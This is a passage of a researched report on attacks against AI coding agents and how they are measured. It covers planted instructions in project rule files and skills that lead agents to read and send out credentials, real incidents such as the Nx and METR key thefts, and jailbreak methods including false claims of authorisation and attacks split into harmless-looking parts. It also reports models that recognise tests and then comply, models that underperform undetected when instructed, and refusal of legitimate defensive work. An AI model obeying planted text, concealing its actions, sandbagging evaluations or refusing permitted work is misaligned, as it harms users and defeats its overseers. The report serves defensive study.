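| Gaining access to credentials | 97.1% | 70.1% |
| Sending data out of the machine | 95.5% | 38.5% |

Qwen Code's failure rate depends on the type of command. It accepted commands to access credentials about seven times in ten, 27 percentage points less often than Gemini CLI. For commands to send data out, it accepted fewer than four in ten, and the gap between the agents grew to 57 points. Neither rate measures completed theft, because an attack counted as successful if the agent accepted the command. If success required confirmed execution, the rate for both agents and all commands together would be one run in 5,629, or about 0.02%.

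The rates in the two rows also can't be multiplied to estimate how often Qwen Code would complete a theft. They come from separate runs with different commands, and an agent that accepts one step may be more likely to accept the other. If a single file requested both steps and each rate stayed the same, Qwen Code would accept both in about 9% to 38.5% of runs. The 38.5% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 65 runs, which reused about 11 distinct commands.

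A better experiment would follow each attack through one run and record every stage, from the agent reading the planted text to the attacker receiving the stolen data. Fu and colleagues recorded the intermediate stages of multi-stage attacks, but in their main figures they count only the last stage.

### Defences and what they cost

The easiest defence is to warn the model. Fu and colleagues tried a general warning that error messages and command output might contain unsafe instructions, and a detailed policy that forbade the kinds of action the attacks needed, such as reading keys, sending local data elsewhere and changing permissions. To measure how much these defences interfered with legitimate work, they also gave the agents legitimate tasks that resembled the attacks, such as deleting old temporary files, where the attack would delete the agent's records.

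| Defence | Sonnet 4.5: attacks completed | Sonnet 4.5: legitimate tasks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: attacks completed | GPT-5.4-mini: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | 94.7% | 100% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| Detailed policy | 6.0% | 60.7% | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning barely helped Claude Sonnet 4.5. The policy stopped most attacks on both models, but it left so many legitimate tasks undone that few programmers would accept it. If ten of 1,000 requests of this sensitive kind were attacks, replacing the warning with the policy would prevent about nine of them and leave 389 of the 990 legitimate tasks undone, based on the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The policy would disrupt ordinary editing less, since the researchers chose tasks that looked like attacks.

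The policy sometimes blocked legitimate work while still letting an attack through. Under it, GPT-5.4-mini never completed the legitimate deletion of temporary files but still deleted its own records for the attacker in 53.3% of trials. The policy worked perfectly against the attack that wasted tokens, where both models refused the repeated retries and still completed the legitimate version of the task. That attack was easy to recognize because it demanded 100 attempts. A request to read a key or change a permission has no such obvious sign, because whether it is harmful depends on who wants it done.

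Zhu and colleagues also tested security rules, which had less effect. Adding them to ordinary skill files raised the share of runs in which the agent gave a warning from 10.1% to 14.8%, but successful attacks fell only from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference that may be due to chance. The agent often gave the warning after the data had been sent out. The researchers recommend that the harness stop the agent as soon as it raises an alert, which would help only when the alert comes before the data is sent.

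Shi and colleagues' detector, Aletheia, doesn't ask the model to recognise an attack at all. It tests whether a rule file requests more access than the task needs. A language model first turns the rule's requests into a list of permissions. The agent then does the task once with all of them and once more for each permission, with that one removed. Aletheia marks a permission as unnecessary if three conditions hold:

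- the result of the run with every permission passes the task's tests;
- the result of the run without that permission passes the same tests;
- removing the permission really did reduce the agent's access.

In Shi and colleagues' example, a programmer asks the agent to rename a function, and a rule requires it to first upload a file to another machine. The upload needs permission to read the file, run a transfer program and connect to the other machine. Aletheia flags the rule if the agent can rename the function correctly in a sandbox that blocks the connection. The agent still sees the malicious instruction there but cannot carry out the upload.

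Aletheia flagged all 314 of the AIShellJack attack rules and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Checking a rule took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But every test used the same simple task, renaming a function. A flag doesn't prove malice, because a rule about publishing a finished program may require access that renaming a function doesn't. The method would also miss an instruction to weaken the code the agent was editing, because that takes no extra permission.

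A rate of three false alarms in 85 could also mean that most flagged files are harmless, if malicious files are rare. Yang and colleagues cite a study that examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. A detector with Aletheia's measured rates would flag all 157, along with nearly 3,500 harmless files, or about 22 false alarms for each real attack. Skills aren't the same as project rules, so this is only an illustration. A reviewer would still have only about 3,600 files to read instead of 98,380.

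None of the 314 attacks was written to defeat Aletheia. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. Fu and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which adaptive attacks defeated defences that had stopped fixed ones, and their own rewording of failed attacks against Codex and Claude Code is a mild form of adaptive attack. Aletheia may be harder to bypass with planted text than a trained refusal, because the sandbox enforces the restriction whatever the model reads. Its weak points are more likely to be how the rule is translated into permissions and how the task is chosen. Two of its developers, Yue Liu and David Lo, also helped to create AIShellJack, so a test on attacks written by other people would be valuable.

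Fu and colleagues would prefer a system that tracks where each piece of text came from and limits the actions that text can prompt. An error message from another team's service could then lead the agent to change its request to that service, but not to open the user's keys. This would address the confused deputy problem directly, but they did not build such a system, so how much it would hinder useful work is unknown.

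### What fake secrets and isolated machines leave out

These experiments begin with the planted material already where the agent will encounter it. In a real attack, someone first has to get a change accepted, persuade people to install a skill or take over a service. The measured rates apply only once that step has succeeded, so they don't measure a programmer's chance of having a key stolen this year. Recorded real-world hijackings provide some evidence about how attackers accomplish that first step.

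The keys in these experiments are also fake and give access to nothing. The theft counts as complete when the key reaches the mock server, but a real thief may find that the key has expired or carries few permissions. Nobody was watching the test machines, whereas a company might notice the unusual connection or cancel the key within minutes.

The settings were also permissive. All these agents could act without human approval, and the mock servers in Fu and colleagues' trials were on the local network. On a programmer's own machine, Codex's default block on network access might stop the same theft. Approval prompts could stop some attacks too, although users who approve nearly every request may well approve a harmful one that looks routine.

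Other differences make the laboratory look safer than real life. A programmer's machine may hold dozens of working credentials, and its agent may run for hours instead of two minutes. An attacker can also plant the same text in many places and needs it to work only occasionally. At the 8.6% rate that Zhu and colleagues measured for bug fixing, 1,000 agents working on a poisoned project would leak about 86 files.

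## Hijacked agents and stolen AI access in real incidents

Attackers also plant instructions for other people's coding agents in the real world. *The Take-Home Test* (2026), by the cloud security company Mitiga, describes an attack on a software developer who was taking what looked like a coding test for a job. Mitiga says the test project contained a plausible website, full documentation and no malware, but also hidden instructions in the documentation and in the rule files that coding agents read.

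The developer opened the project in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and asked how to run it. The agent could run commands without approval. In 1 minute and 51 seconds, it read the developer's AWS key, checked which account the key belonged to, looked up the infrastructure within reach and searched the project for more secrets. It then sent the results to the attacker through a tool server specified in the project's own settings. The hidden text included an instruction not to mention this. Security software on the machine raised no alert because, according to Mitiga, developers run these commands every day.

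The stolen key was a long-lived key for an automated build system, so it would keep working after the developer cleaned the laptop. Mitiga lists what a thief could do with such a key, from creating new accounts to altering the company's software, but doesn't say which of these the attacker did. It also doesn't date the attack or name the victim. Mitiga sells protection against such attacks, and no independent confirmation of its account seems to exist.

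If the account is accurate, fairly ordinary precautions would have limited the damage. Approval prompts would have given the developer a chance to stop the agent, a short-lived token would soon have expired, and a disposable virtual machine would have held no company keys to steal.

### Two attacks from 2025

Attackers have tried to turn victims' own agents against them since at least July 2025, when an attacker got malicious code into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant extension for Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add the code to the extension's public repository. An automatic release then delivered it to users.

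INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database of software flaws, explains that the code was supposed to call Amazon's command-line agent. A syntax error prevented the call, and AWS says the code changed nothing in any customer's systems. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater". AWS doesn't say whether the error was deliberate. Either way, the malicious code had already passed through the release process.

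The following month's attack on Nx did far more damage. Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. According to the Nx team's report, *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), attackers stole the token used to publish Nx packages and put out malicious versions for four hours. When someone installed one, a script searched the machine for secrets and posted them on GitHub under the victim's account. The script also looked for installed AI tools and tried to use them in the search.

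Malware already running on the machine gave the agents their instructions directly, so this wasn't prompt injection. It was closer to stealing a machine with an agent logged in. The malware also tried to start the agents with their approval prompts switched off.

*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the attack exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 distinct secrets that investigators verified. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

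The agents contributed little to this. Only about half of the victims had one installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of requests, default limits on folder access blocked almost a quarter of those to Gemini, and many other searches covered only Nx's own folder. Overall, the AI step got data out in under a quarter of cases. The 20,000 or so files it exposed contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, so the non-AI part of the malware did most of the harm.

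The attackers changed their instructions to the agents during the campaign. One version claimed the search was part of an authorised security test, and Wiz links that wording to refusals. The same pretext worked well for the attackers in the recovered logs, perhaps because they could reword a refused request or open a new session, which a script with one fixed request can't do.

The Nx attack continued to cause damage after the malicious packages were removed. The Hacker News (2026) reports Google's finding that a group called UNC6426 used a developer's GitHub token, stolen through the attack, to take over a company's AWS environment within 72 hours. The group got in through the arrangement that lets GitHub build jobs obtain temporary AWS credentials, then copied stored files and destroyed data in live systems. The credentials' expiry offered little protection because the attackers could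 use the stolen GitHub access to obtain new ones.

### Keys taken from AI companies

In both 2025 cases, the attackers wanted to use the agent on the victim's machine. Other attackers want to steal the victim's access to an AI model, which they can then use from anywhere.

Anthropic describes how GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, went from stealing data to stealing AI credentials. The group had previously broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms. It took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The group then planted malicious instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated evaluations. The system output the credentials it held, including the vendor's working keys for several AI providers.

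GTG-50020 switched to using the stolen keys for its own attacks, continuing to probe the vendor while attacking unrelated targets. A later campaign from the same infrastructure targeted roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The attackers repeated one method that had worked, with small changes for each company. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the companies they breached. The group never got the pre-release Claude model it was looking for.

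In March 2026, an attacker stole a key that an AI agent used to access its model from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server through a web application that AI had largely written. A flaw in the application silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and got the key by asking an agent for it, without having to plant text for the agent to read.

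Over the next three weeks, the attacker used model access worth about $600,000. METR didn't have to pay because the model's developer had provided the credits for free. METR doesn't say what the attacker used the model for.

Nobody noticed for so long because METR's staff often run very large evaluations and were used to seeing unexplained errors about usage limits. They also had no bill to alert them, and at the time they could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

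In May, a second campaign targeted METR. The attackers used agents to look for flaws in its public systems, tried passwords against its login services and attempted to phish its staff. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to leading models. GTG-50020 had similar aims, but neither METR nor Anthropic says the same people were responsible.

### What a stolen key is worth

Anthropic says that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it for free computing, and that anything the thief does with it appears to come from the owner.

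The resale market is large enough to have its own dealers. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70% to 90% on normal subscription prices. If usage sold at the same discounts, the access taken from METR would have sold for roughly $60,000 to $180,000. Google found that the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Buyers look for coding tools as well as chatbots, and IT Brief Australia reports that some malware now searches coding assistants' settings files for keys.

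Kirk, who works for the identity company Okta, also examined data stolen from 5,871 infected machines and released by criminals in August 2026. The data contained dozens of working keys and thousands of valid session tokens for AI and other technology services. A session token keeps a user logged in, so a thief who copies one can skip the password and the second login step.

Some of the sellers also cheat their customers. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole their real Anthropic accounts. It then sold those accounts to other resellers.

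Free computing matters because agents use many tokens, and on simulated networks they get further when testers allow them more tokens. A thief using someone else's key has much less reason to stop an agent that is making slow progress. The key's owner pays the bill. Kirk mentions one victim who was billed $25,000 and another who lost nearly $1 million. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks, and in that time they broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack a non-profit organisation.

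GTG-50029, a French-speaking activist working alone, spent a month in the spring of 2026 attacking political parties, news organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers, using only stolen keys to run Claude. The activist wrote a program that searched public software containers for exposed keys, tested them and spread requests across those that worked. Spreading the requests mixed the activist's traffic with that of the keys' legitimate owners.

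The campaign tracked 42 targets and gained internal access to at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, and about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, some of which revealed people's political opinions. The activist combined this material with data from older breaches and published a dark web service where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

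### When the verified customer is not the user

These thefts undermine any safeguard that depends on knowing the customer, because the developer verified the key's owner, not the thief using it. Biometric Update cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that permanent keys don't prove the identity of whoever presents them.

Stolen access is riskiest when the customer it belongs to has been verified and given fewer restrictions. Anthropic lets approved security professionals do work that it would otherwise block, and some testers receive models with their safeguards removed. Someone who stole a key from one of these users could get the same looser restrictions. This doesn't appear to have happened at METR, which keeps such keys behind separate barriers. The researcher whose server was breached had no access to them, and the stolen key worked only for public models.

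Stolen access also makes it less effective to monitor accounts over time. If an attacker spreads the requests for one intrusion over ten stolen keys, each account contains only part of the attack, mixed with its owner's normal work. A developer would have to recognise the same attacker across accounts. Anthropic did eventually find GTG-50029, so this isn't impossible.

Stolen access also makes statistics about banned users harder to interpret. One attacker may appear as several accounts, and an account that looks like a criminal's may belong to a victim.

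Resellers cause a similar problem even when nobody has stolen anything, because a developer can check every account holder without checking the people who send the requests. Kirk describes one such service, Poison Claude, which collected promotional credits from AWS, sold access to Anthropic's models, and had nearly 900 active users.

Stricter identity checks would help against fake accounts, but criminals have found ways around some of them. GTG-50020 ran imitation verification pages that relayed a victim's details to a genuine service. The victim completed a real identity check, and the attackers captured the verified session.

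Limits on the key seem more promising. Kirk recommends spending caps and limits on which internet addresses can use a key. A cap could have stopped the METR thief early. Address restrictions would stop a thief on another network, but not the attacker in Google's six-hour case, who ran agents inside the victim's cloud environment. NIST recommends giving agents credentials that work only for the intended recipient and only for as long as necessary.

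### How many cases are confirmed

Attacks like these are a different kind of evidence from researchers' demonstrations and newly discovered flaws, though news reports often put them side by side. A demonstration shows that an agent can be hijacked under certain conditions, while a flaw is an opportunity that criminals may never have used. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), for example, discloses that software behind Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a malicious project once the user had agreed to trust the project. The 2025 incident, by contrast, was an actual attempt to exploit Amazon's users.

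During the May campaign, METR had also accidentally exposed a way to read unpublished evaluation data. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The attackers had probed the same system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

The table separates what happened in each case from who has confirmed it.

| Case | Did an agent obey an outsider? | Did the attacker use stolen AI access? | Source of the evidence |
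|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | No, the code failed | No | AWS, the affected company |
| Nx | Yes, on some machines | Yes, through installed agents | The Nx team, and Wiz's study of the leaked files |
| METR, March 2026 | Yes | Yes, for an unknown purpose | METR, the victim |
| GTG-50020 | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |
| GTG-50029 | None described | Yes | Anthropic |
| Mitiga's coding test | Yes | None described | Mitiga |

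An agent obeyed an outsider in four of these six cases. A named victim confirmed two of them, Nx and METR. The other two, GTG-50020 and the coding test, rest on one company's account of an unnamed victim. They are also the only two of the four in which the attacker used planted text, so the form of hijacking that researchers have studied most has the weakest public confirmation.

Stolen AI access is better established. Besides the four cases in the table, the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key, and the attacker in the OALABS logs used a copied Claude installation.

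There have been at least four hijackings. Anthropic says that several attackers used prompt injection to extract keys from services that pass customers' requests on to AI models, but it doesn't list the incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google has also described a criminal group, UNC6780, whose malware places malicious files in the project folders that coding assistants use. Channel Insider's *Google Warns AI Agent Attacks Put MSPs, Cloud Customers at Risk* adds that settings in these files direct the assistants to run harmful set-up commands. These are real attacks, but neither article says how many assistants ran the commands.

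Some victims may also never find out. The agent in Mitiga's case used ordinary commands under the developer's own account and had instructions not to mention them. A company that later found the stolen key in use might reasonably conclude that someone had leaked it.

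## Tests of whether an agent agrees to attack

An attacker who has bought or stolen access to a model still has to get it to help with an attack. Researchers test whether an agent will help by giving it harmful requests and counting how many it acts on. The result depends heavily on which requests they choose and what they count as agreement.

### What goes into a willingness test

Testers need some requests that the agent should refuse, such as writing malware, and some that it should carry out, such as analysing the results of a penetration test. Without the permitted requests, an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. Ambiguous requests are harder to score. Scanning a named website for weaknesses is routine with the owner's permission but may be the start of an attack without it, so testers have to decide beforehand which response they consider right.

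*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) includes nine tasks of this ambiguous kind. Each tells the agent to examine, without authorisation, part of a real website, such as an airport's parking page or the login page of an electricity grid operator. The testers record whether the agent refuses and whether it gathers context before deciding. The agent might never attack the site, but the testers treat a detailed plan for probing it as a risk because a person or a less cautious model could carry the plan out. They acknowledge the criticism that planning an attack is not the same as making one.

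The tools in a test can be real or simulated. A simulated tool returns an invented reply when the agent asks for a scan or a file transfer. This takes few resources and harms nobody, but the agent may notice that the replies are fake. Real tools in a sealed environment show whether the action would have worked, as well as whether the agent tried it.

*AgentHarm* (2024), an early benchmark of harmful multi-step agent tasks, used simulated tools. It scored ability as well as willingness, which matters for jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its refusal training) because a jailbroken model may agree to a task and then do it badly. 30% of the tasks were left unpublished so that later models could not learn them in training. *AgentHarm* found that the leading models of the time often complied without any jailbreak.

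Testers also need a rule for recognising a refusal. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of attacking and defending agents, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains no tool call and matches one of a list of phrases expressing apology, inability or policy. An agent that apologises but runs the command has therefore not refused, which seems right. The study also counts blocks by the provider's filter as refusals. It ends a run at the first refusal, whereas a real attacker would probably ask again. On Cybench, it scores a refused attempt as a failure, so its capability score also depends on willingness.

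In the skill-file experiment by Yang and colleagues, only 112 of the 843 failed attacks ended in an explicit refusal, so it would be a mistake to count every failed attack as a refusal.

### Why a refusal in chat settles little

A chatbot that receives one harmful request makes one decision, but an agent twenty steps into a task has a long record of commands and results to work from, most of it the agent's own work. The next step may be as small as trying a password it found a minute earlier. Often nobody has asked for that step, because the user only set a goal and the agent chose how to reach it. Refusal training then has to get the agent to stop its own plan without a new request to prompt the refusal.

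Older benchmarks showed that refusal depends on the form of the task. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen sets of malicious coding prompts, including RMCBench, from 2024. RMCBench's developers gave 473 prompts to 11 models, which refused only 28.7% of them. The models refused 40.4% of requests to write malicious code from a description but only 11.5% of requests that came with code to work on, which is how programmers nearly always use coding agents.

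The review also covers RedCode, which tested 19 models as agents that could run commands in a sandbox. The agents rejected harmful requests in ordinary language less often than those written as code. This seems to conflict with the RMCBench result, although the tasks differed. It would be unwise to assume that one format is always safer.

The length of a test matters as well as its form. Anthropic's policy specialists read long test conversations with Claude Mythos 5.1 and found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. These tests did not involve intrusions, but an intrusion gives an agent many more chances to do either.

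### Results for current models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains the most detailed recent results. Its Claude Code test has 61 malicious prompts, including requests for malware and covert monitoring software, and 61 that Anthropic's policy permits, such as requests to run network scans. Anthropic gave each model the normal Claude Code tools and ran every prompt ten times. In a separate test, the model had control of a computer and received 112 harmful tasks involving surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse. The table also includes a chat test in seven languages that covers 16 policy areas.

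| Model | Chat: harmless replies to harmful requests | Claude Code: malicious requests refused | Claude Code: permitted requests helped with | Computer use: harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 94.7% | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 96.3% | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

A model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 score almost the same in chat but differ by seven points in Claude Code. Opus 5 also had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in Claude Code but the highest for harmful tasks in computer use. The tests cover different subjects, so comparing the columns doesn't isolate the effect of having tools.

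Anthropic ran all of these tests without the classifiers it uses on its public service, so the table mostly measures the refusal the models learned in training. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards. A probe reads the model's internal activity to pick out conversations about cyber topics, and a classifier then helps decide which to block. In Anthropic's own coverage test, the classifiers caught essentially every harmful example. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which may still answer it.

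Anthropic also tests Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on. In one test, another AI model plays the attacker and tries to get Fable 5.1 to complete an attack, such as one using ransomware, in a sealed environment. The attacking model can make up to 400 calls, learns when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. An automatic check records whether the attack worked. This test resembles the behavior of a persistent attacker much more closely than a list of single prompts does. Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

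OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. It also reports that Astra handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. The overview gives no refusal rates for cyber requests, so these improvements can't be compared with Anthropic's figures.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. According to NIST, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models tested, responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow an outsider's malicious instructions. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models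 Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the model weights locally, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have blocked any requests.

These models date from 2025, and later versions may refuse more. The American models in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, so DeepSeek's poor result may have more to do with its training than with the release of its weights. A determined attacker could still retrain any open-weight model to stop refusing.

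### Claims of permission

Attackers most often get past refusals with a pretext, usually a claim that the target's owner has authorised a security test. Attackers in both the OALABS and Gambit cases made this claim. The agent can't verify it from the conversation alone. To be useful to honest testers, a model still has to give such claims some weight, which liars can exploit.

In an Anthropic audit, one AI model tests another across about 4,100 sessions. A judge model scores, among other things, how readily the tested model treats an unverifiable claim of permission as verified and then does something it would otherwise decline. Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and about as readily as Mythos 5, but it refused more malicious requests than Opus 5 in the Claude Code test. Resistance to harmful requests and resistance to false claims of permission seem to be partly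 separate, so a test without such claims can rank models incorrectly on how well they resist an attacker who lies.

The audit also has a weakness, because Mythos 5 both judged the sessions and helped run them. If the same stories tend to work on both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the judge may miss some of the most important cases.

Pretexts don't always work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a tester who emailed an agent and asked it to send her a message that appeared to come from another account. She presented this as a technical challenge, flattered the agent, and then called the request an experiment with no victim. The agent identified it as email spoofing and kept refusing. Forging a sender's address is suspicious whatever the explanation, so this pretext was probably easier to resist than a claim of permission for a routine network scan. A single case is also weak evidence of how other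 agents would respond.

### Attacks divided into harmless parts

Another common method is to divide an attack into parts that each look harmless, as GTG-1002 did. Requests for a program that compresses files, one that sends files to a server and one that runs at a set time are all ordinary, but an attacker could combine the three programs to steal a company's documents. If the attacker asks for each in a new conversation, no single conversation contains the plan.

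Testers from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws in a sandbox. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. The testers reported 11 possible successes. Anthropic reviewed these and found that one was permitted defensive work, and that in the other ten the testers had divided the task into requests that looked defensive or educational.

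Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the parts that turned Fable 5.1's harmless-looking output into an attack. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have achieved comparable results without Fable 5.1. If so, Fable 5.1 provided little or no uplift. Giving the same testers the same tasks and hours with only the weaker model would test this.

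A test that scores one request at a time can't detect an attack made up of requests that Anthropic's policy permits individually, because the test would correctly count helping with each request as good behaviour. Testers have to score the finished attack instead.

### What a refusal rate means over many tries

Attackers can also repeat a request. If an agent refuses each try with probability *r*, and each try is independent of the others, the chance that it complies at least once in *n* tries is:

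1 − *r*ⁿ

An agent that refuses half of all requests has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of complying at least once in three tries. If it refuses 90% of requests, the chance is about 65% over ten tries. If it refuses 99%, the chance is still about 63% over 100 tries.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real refusals probably don't work that way. Opus 5's refusal rate of 83.6% in the Claude Code test would result if it always complied with ten of the 61 malicious prompts and never with the rest, or if it complied with every prompt about one time in six. In the first case, three tries at a randomly chosen prompt would succeed no more often than one try, about 16% of the time. In the second, at least one of the three tries would succeed about 42% of the time.

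Anthropic's prompt-injection tests suggest that successes cluster. An automated attacker made 200 attempts to hijack Sonnet 5 in each of 40 coding scenarios, and about 0.3% of the attempts worked. If those successes had been spread at random, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one, but only seven did. An attacker limited to a well-defended target would gain less from repetition than the formula predicts, while one who can choose among many targets or methods could concentrate on the weak ones.

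The assumption also fails when an attacker learns from each refusal and rewords the request, which may improve the odds with every try. Repeated refusals can also draw the developer's attention, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

An agent that refuses every request in a test may still comply with some requests after release. If an agent complied 3% of the time, about one in twenty tests of 100 independent trials would still show no compliance. A test of 100 trials without compliance is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 78% chance of getting the agent to comply at least once. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without compliance to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%.

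Repeating the same prompts only partly meets that need, because ten runs of 61 prompts give 610 results but still cover only 61 malicious requests. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on this test is about 41 runs, and just five prompts could account for all of it. Small differences between models in such tests are best treated as provisional.

### Wrongful refusals and identity checks

Refusing legitimate requests mostly harms defenders. An attacker can lie, reword the request or switch to another model. A defender may be limited to the model their employer has approved, and may be trying to contain a break-in when the agent refuses.

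Small failure rates add up over a long job. In Anthropic's Claude Code test, Mythos 5.1 failed to help with 1.6% of the permitted requests. If each of 20 requests in a defensive job carried that risk independently, about 28% of jobs would meet at least one failure. The same calculation gives about 6% for Opus 5 and 47% for Sonnet 5. Failures should be rarer in ordinary security work, since Anthropic chose sensitive requests for the test.

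Stricter refusals can make an agent less useful. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. However, Mythos 5 refused the same share of malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with more of the permitted ones, which suggests that better models or better training can reduce this tradeoff.

Classifiers also wrongly block some requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says Fable 5's safeguards intervene on roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries, counting the safeguards for biology and AI research as well as cybersecurity. He found this annoying but worth accepting, because the blocked queries go to Opus and the practical alternative would be to use Opus for everything. That argument is weaker for a security specialist, whose queries would trigger the safeguards far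 more often.

Anthropic has tried to make its restrictions less of a hindrance to defenders. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but not in compiled programs, which customers usually receive. Defenders normally have the source code for their own software, so having it is a rough sign of authorisation. This sign is less reliable for open-source software, because attackers can download the source code too.

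Developers can also use identity checks to keep strict refusals for the public and relax them for people they have vetted. Anthropic plans to offer Mythos 5.1's looser cyber safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first, then expand access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Vetting users is more reliable than judging a request by its wording, but it doesn't establish that an attack is authorised. A genuine penetration tester can still attack a company that never hired them, and a thief can steal the tester's key. An AI developer could check authorisation more directly by asking users to prove that they control a website before its agent tests it. Companies that issue security certificates for websites already require similar proof. It would be harder to get for internal networks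 and for systems that belong to a contractor's client.

### When a model recognises the test

Tests of an agent's willingness to attack predict its real behaviour only if it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Models often show signs of recognising a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. This figure alone doesn't measure whether recognition changed what Astra did.

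If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the result could be biased in either direction. A model that behaves better when it believes it is being tested will look less willing to attack than it would be in real use. But if a model complies because it has concluded that nobody can be hurt, the test exaggerates its willingness to attack a real target. There is some evidence of this second problem. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In some transcripts, the translation indicated that the model had identified the environment as fake and the exercise as a test of refusal, yet it complied. Anthropic used mostly an early version of the model and looked at transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so the finding shows that this happens but not how often.

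Reading the model's written reasoning may not show which effect is at work. Anthropic's tool also found cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so in its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and that when testers instructed Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without being detected.

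Testers can instead make the test harder to recognise. Anthropic starts some of its audit sessions from copies of real work by its own staff, with real tools connected to isolated computers. It does this sparingly because a record of one model's work can look unnatural to another model, and too many sessions built on the same material would mostly measure behaviour in that one situation.

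## Tests of how far an agent can carry an attack

An agent that agrees to carry out an attack may still be unable to finish it. Testers give the agent a goal in a sealed environment and record how far it gets. They have moved from short puzzles to simulated companies because models kept solving the easier tests, and a test that every strong model passes can't be used to tell which model is stronger.

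### Puzzles that test one skill

The oldest tests are capture-the-flag tasks, which come from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a short string of text, the flag, behind a deliberate flaw in a program or website, and a player who exploits the flaw can read it. Scoring is simple, because the player either has the flag or doesn't. Cybench, published in 2024, collected 40 such tasks and measured the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it.

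In April 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran a competition between AI and human teams. The AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). The humans did far better on the last challenges, which took several steps.

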